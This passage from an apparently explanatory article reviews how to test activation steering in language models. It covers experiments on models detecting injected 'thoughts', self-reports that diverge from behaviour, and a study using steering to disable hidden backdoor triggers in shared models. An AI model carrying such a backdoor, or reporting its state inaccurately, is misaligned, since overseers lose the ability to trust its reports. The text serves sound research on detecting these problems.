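When steering was optional, neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-32B used it in about 1,000 attempts at school maths problems. When the instructions required it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 82% to 84%. The baseline had no steering tools, so part of the smaller model's loss may have come from having to call a tool in the middle of a problem. Requiring the models to call a tool that did nothing would measure that part of the loss.

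In another test, a simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, even correct ones. Some of the problems were impossible. Qwen3-8B steered itself in up to 68% of these conversations. The user's tone mattered most. The rate was around 10% when the user was neutral or aggressive and close to 70% when the user was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B stayed below 10% throughout.

Qwen3-8B's second most common choice was "dumbed down", which it had hardly ever picked in the free-choice test. Black and Bloom suggest that it was reacting to the pressure, perhaps by reaching for something like an off switch. But the maths tests also offered a shorter list, mostly productivity vectors plus "dumbed down" and "ego death", and a model will pick an odd option more often when it has fewer alternatives. The first pick also comes before any steering, so it shows how the model responds to a sarcastic user and a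 list of names but can't show that the vector brought relief.

### Noticing a disturbance and naming it

Research on whether models can report steering grew out of an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a "thought", added a vector for a concept in some trials, and asked what they noticed. The best models sometimes reported a thought and named the concept. Production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector. Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

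*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) found that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B named the concept 20% of the time, matching the rate reported for Claude. But a LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, found no successes by Lindsey's strict criterion in a model about fifty times larger than the 8B one.

Noticing a disturbance is easier than naming it, and even apparent noticing can be false. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small models whether they detected an injected thought and, with the same vector active, whether the Moon was made of green cheese. Let $\Delta$ be the change that steering causes in the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The evidence of detection is then

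$$\Delta_{\text{thought}} - \Delta_{\text{Moon}}$$

If the vector raises the score by 3 on both questions, the difference is 0, and the model has only become more inclined to say yes. This is roughly what happened across a range of such questions, where the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. Claude may behave differently because it is far larger.

A shift towards "yes" can't explain every success. Hahami and colleagues also asked models which of ten sentences had received the vector, and the models answered correctly up to 88% of the time. None of the possible answers was "yes", so the models must have had some information about where the vector had been added.

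Models may still mistake other disturbances for steering. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that works like the rat's third lever. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had seemed good at detecting steering, with few false alarms in ordinary trials, but they also reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as an answer, they couldn't tell the altered prompts from steering. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting interference with their activations.

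Part of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and the change doesn't directly produce the answer. Someone testing a steered model doesn't need to settle the definition. If the model reports that something is wrong, the cause may be the steering vector or an odd prompt, and the report doesn't identify which vector is active.

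A model's failure to report a change is even less informative. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether anything had changed, both in runs where their activations had been altered and in sham runs where they had not. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

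The activations did contain the information, however. A simple classifier could use them to tell altered runs from sham runs with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A copy of one model trained to report such changes got all 200 test runs right. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer to the question, but its stated confidence was lower when its activations had been altered.

These results don't directly contradict the positive ones, because Ferrara's interventions included blanking, scaling and adding noise to activations, while Lindsey and the UK AISI team added vectors for recognisable concepts. Ferrara's models also had no more than 15 billion weights. But the results agree with those of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who saw signs of detection in the middle of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights even when the model wrote that nothing had been injected. Giving the model accurate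 information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So the same model can seem almost unable to detect steering or moderately good at it, depending on the prompt.

Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026, reviews the first year of this research. Shiller reran existing experiments on many models, tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and looked at how models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their accuracy. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising models belong to companies that don't give outsiders the access needed for the test, so he argues that researchers inside those companies should have to show that their models are different.

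Even when a model reports its state accurately, the report may not predict its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strengths to four models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A vector could therefore make a model describe itself as cautious without making it act cautiously.

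### Random directions as an active placebo

Running a model with the steering strength set to zero is like giving an inactive pill, because it controls only for the prompt and the software. The random vectors that several steering studies used as controls are closer to an active placebo because, like the steering vector, they disturb the model's activations.

A random vector has to disturb the model enough to be a fair placebo. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, ignoring the sign, so a random vector will barely overlap with the directions the model uses. Ferrara points out that it therefore does less damage than a real steering vector of the same length, which makes the real one look more special than it is. The comparison is fairer if the random vectors are matched by effect, as in Raj's capability study.

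One random vector isn't enough either, since it may happen to work unusually well or badly. If testers try $k$ random vectors and $b$ of them do at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by luck is about

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + k}$$

With three random vectors, $p$ can't fall below 0.25 even if the real vector beats them all. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), a study of backdoors, shows why the comparison matters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Individuals share thousands of models online with their refusals removed, and the researchers were concerned that an uploader could add a backdoor at the same time. They used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights.

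One direction came from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to build a detector for backdoored models. Steering along it was no better at removing backdoors than steering along random directions. Without the random directions as a control, any backdoor that happened to stop working would have looked like a success for the chosen direction. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention removed the backdoor from every model in a family without breaking any of them.

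Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. A written answer, like the maths solutions in Raj's study, gives steering many chances to go wrong. If each token had a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a one-letter answer would almost never derail, but about 39% of 500-token answers would.

### The minimum set of controls

Every steering test needs the first four controls in this table. The last three are for tests that rely on the model's reports about itself.

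| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The same prompt and tools with the strength at zero | Effects of the wording or the set-up |
| At least 19 random vectors, matched by effect | Any disturbance giving the same result |
| Written answers as well as multiple choice | Damage that a one-letter answer hides |
| Raters who don't know which answers came from steering | The raters' own expectations |
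| Questions whose answer is plainly "no" | A general shift towards "yes" |
| A prompt that pushes the same topic without steering | Sensitivity to anything unusual |
| An unsteered copy of the model that reads the same text | Clues in the visible text |

Testers should hide the vector's name from the model whenever the prompt mentions steering. If the model has to identify a vector, they should also compare the answers it gives with the steered cache to those it gives after the cache is cleared. Some studies already combine several of these controls. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests models that read images, uses random directions, shuffled labels and a check for bias towards "yes". It also varies the picture separately from the injected concept.

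Blinding can fail with steered text as it does with drugs, because repetition or odd wording may reveal which answers were steered. Testers can check for this by asking raters to guess which ones were. If raters guess much better than chance, their ratings may reflect their opinion of steering, so measures that need no judgement, such as whether a maths answer is correct, deserve more weight.
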